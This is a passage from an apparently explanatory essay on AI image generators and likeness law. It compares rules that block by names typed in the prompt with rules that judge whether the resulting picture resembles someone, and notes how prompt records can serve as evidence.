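| Describes A's eyes without a name; only the eyes are recognisable | Nobody | A, if the eyes are enough to identify A | Nobody, but the union needs notice |
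| Names nobody; looks like A | Nobody | A | A, if the studio intended the likeness |
| Names A and B; looks like C | A and B | C | Unclear, if nobody intended the likeness |

A rule about names restricts a picture that depicts nobody in the first row, but permits an ordinary likeness in the fifth. In the last row, the two rules protect entirely different people. A rule about names would give A and B control over a picture in which nobody could recognize them, and would give no say to C, whom the user may never have heard of.

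A company can apply a rule about names before it generates anything, and users can predict what the rule will block. A rule about the result can apply only once the picture exists, and reasonable viewers may still disagree about whether they recognise someone. But the rule about the result is closer to what most of these laws protect, and to the interest Kirkpatrick describes in being the author of one's own apparent actions.

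The names a user typed can still be useful evidence under a rule about the result. If a user typed A's name and published a face that looks like A, a court is unlikely to believe the resemblance was a coincidence. If the face looked like C instead, the record of the request would support the user's claim that they weren't trying to imitate C. That record wouldn't help much if they kept using the picture after C pointed out the likeness.
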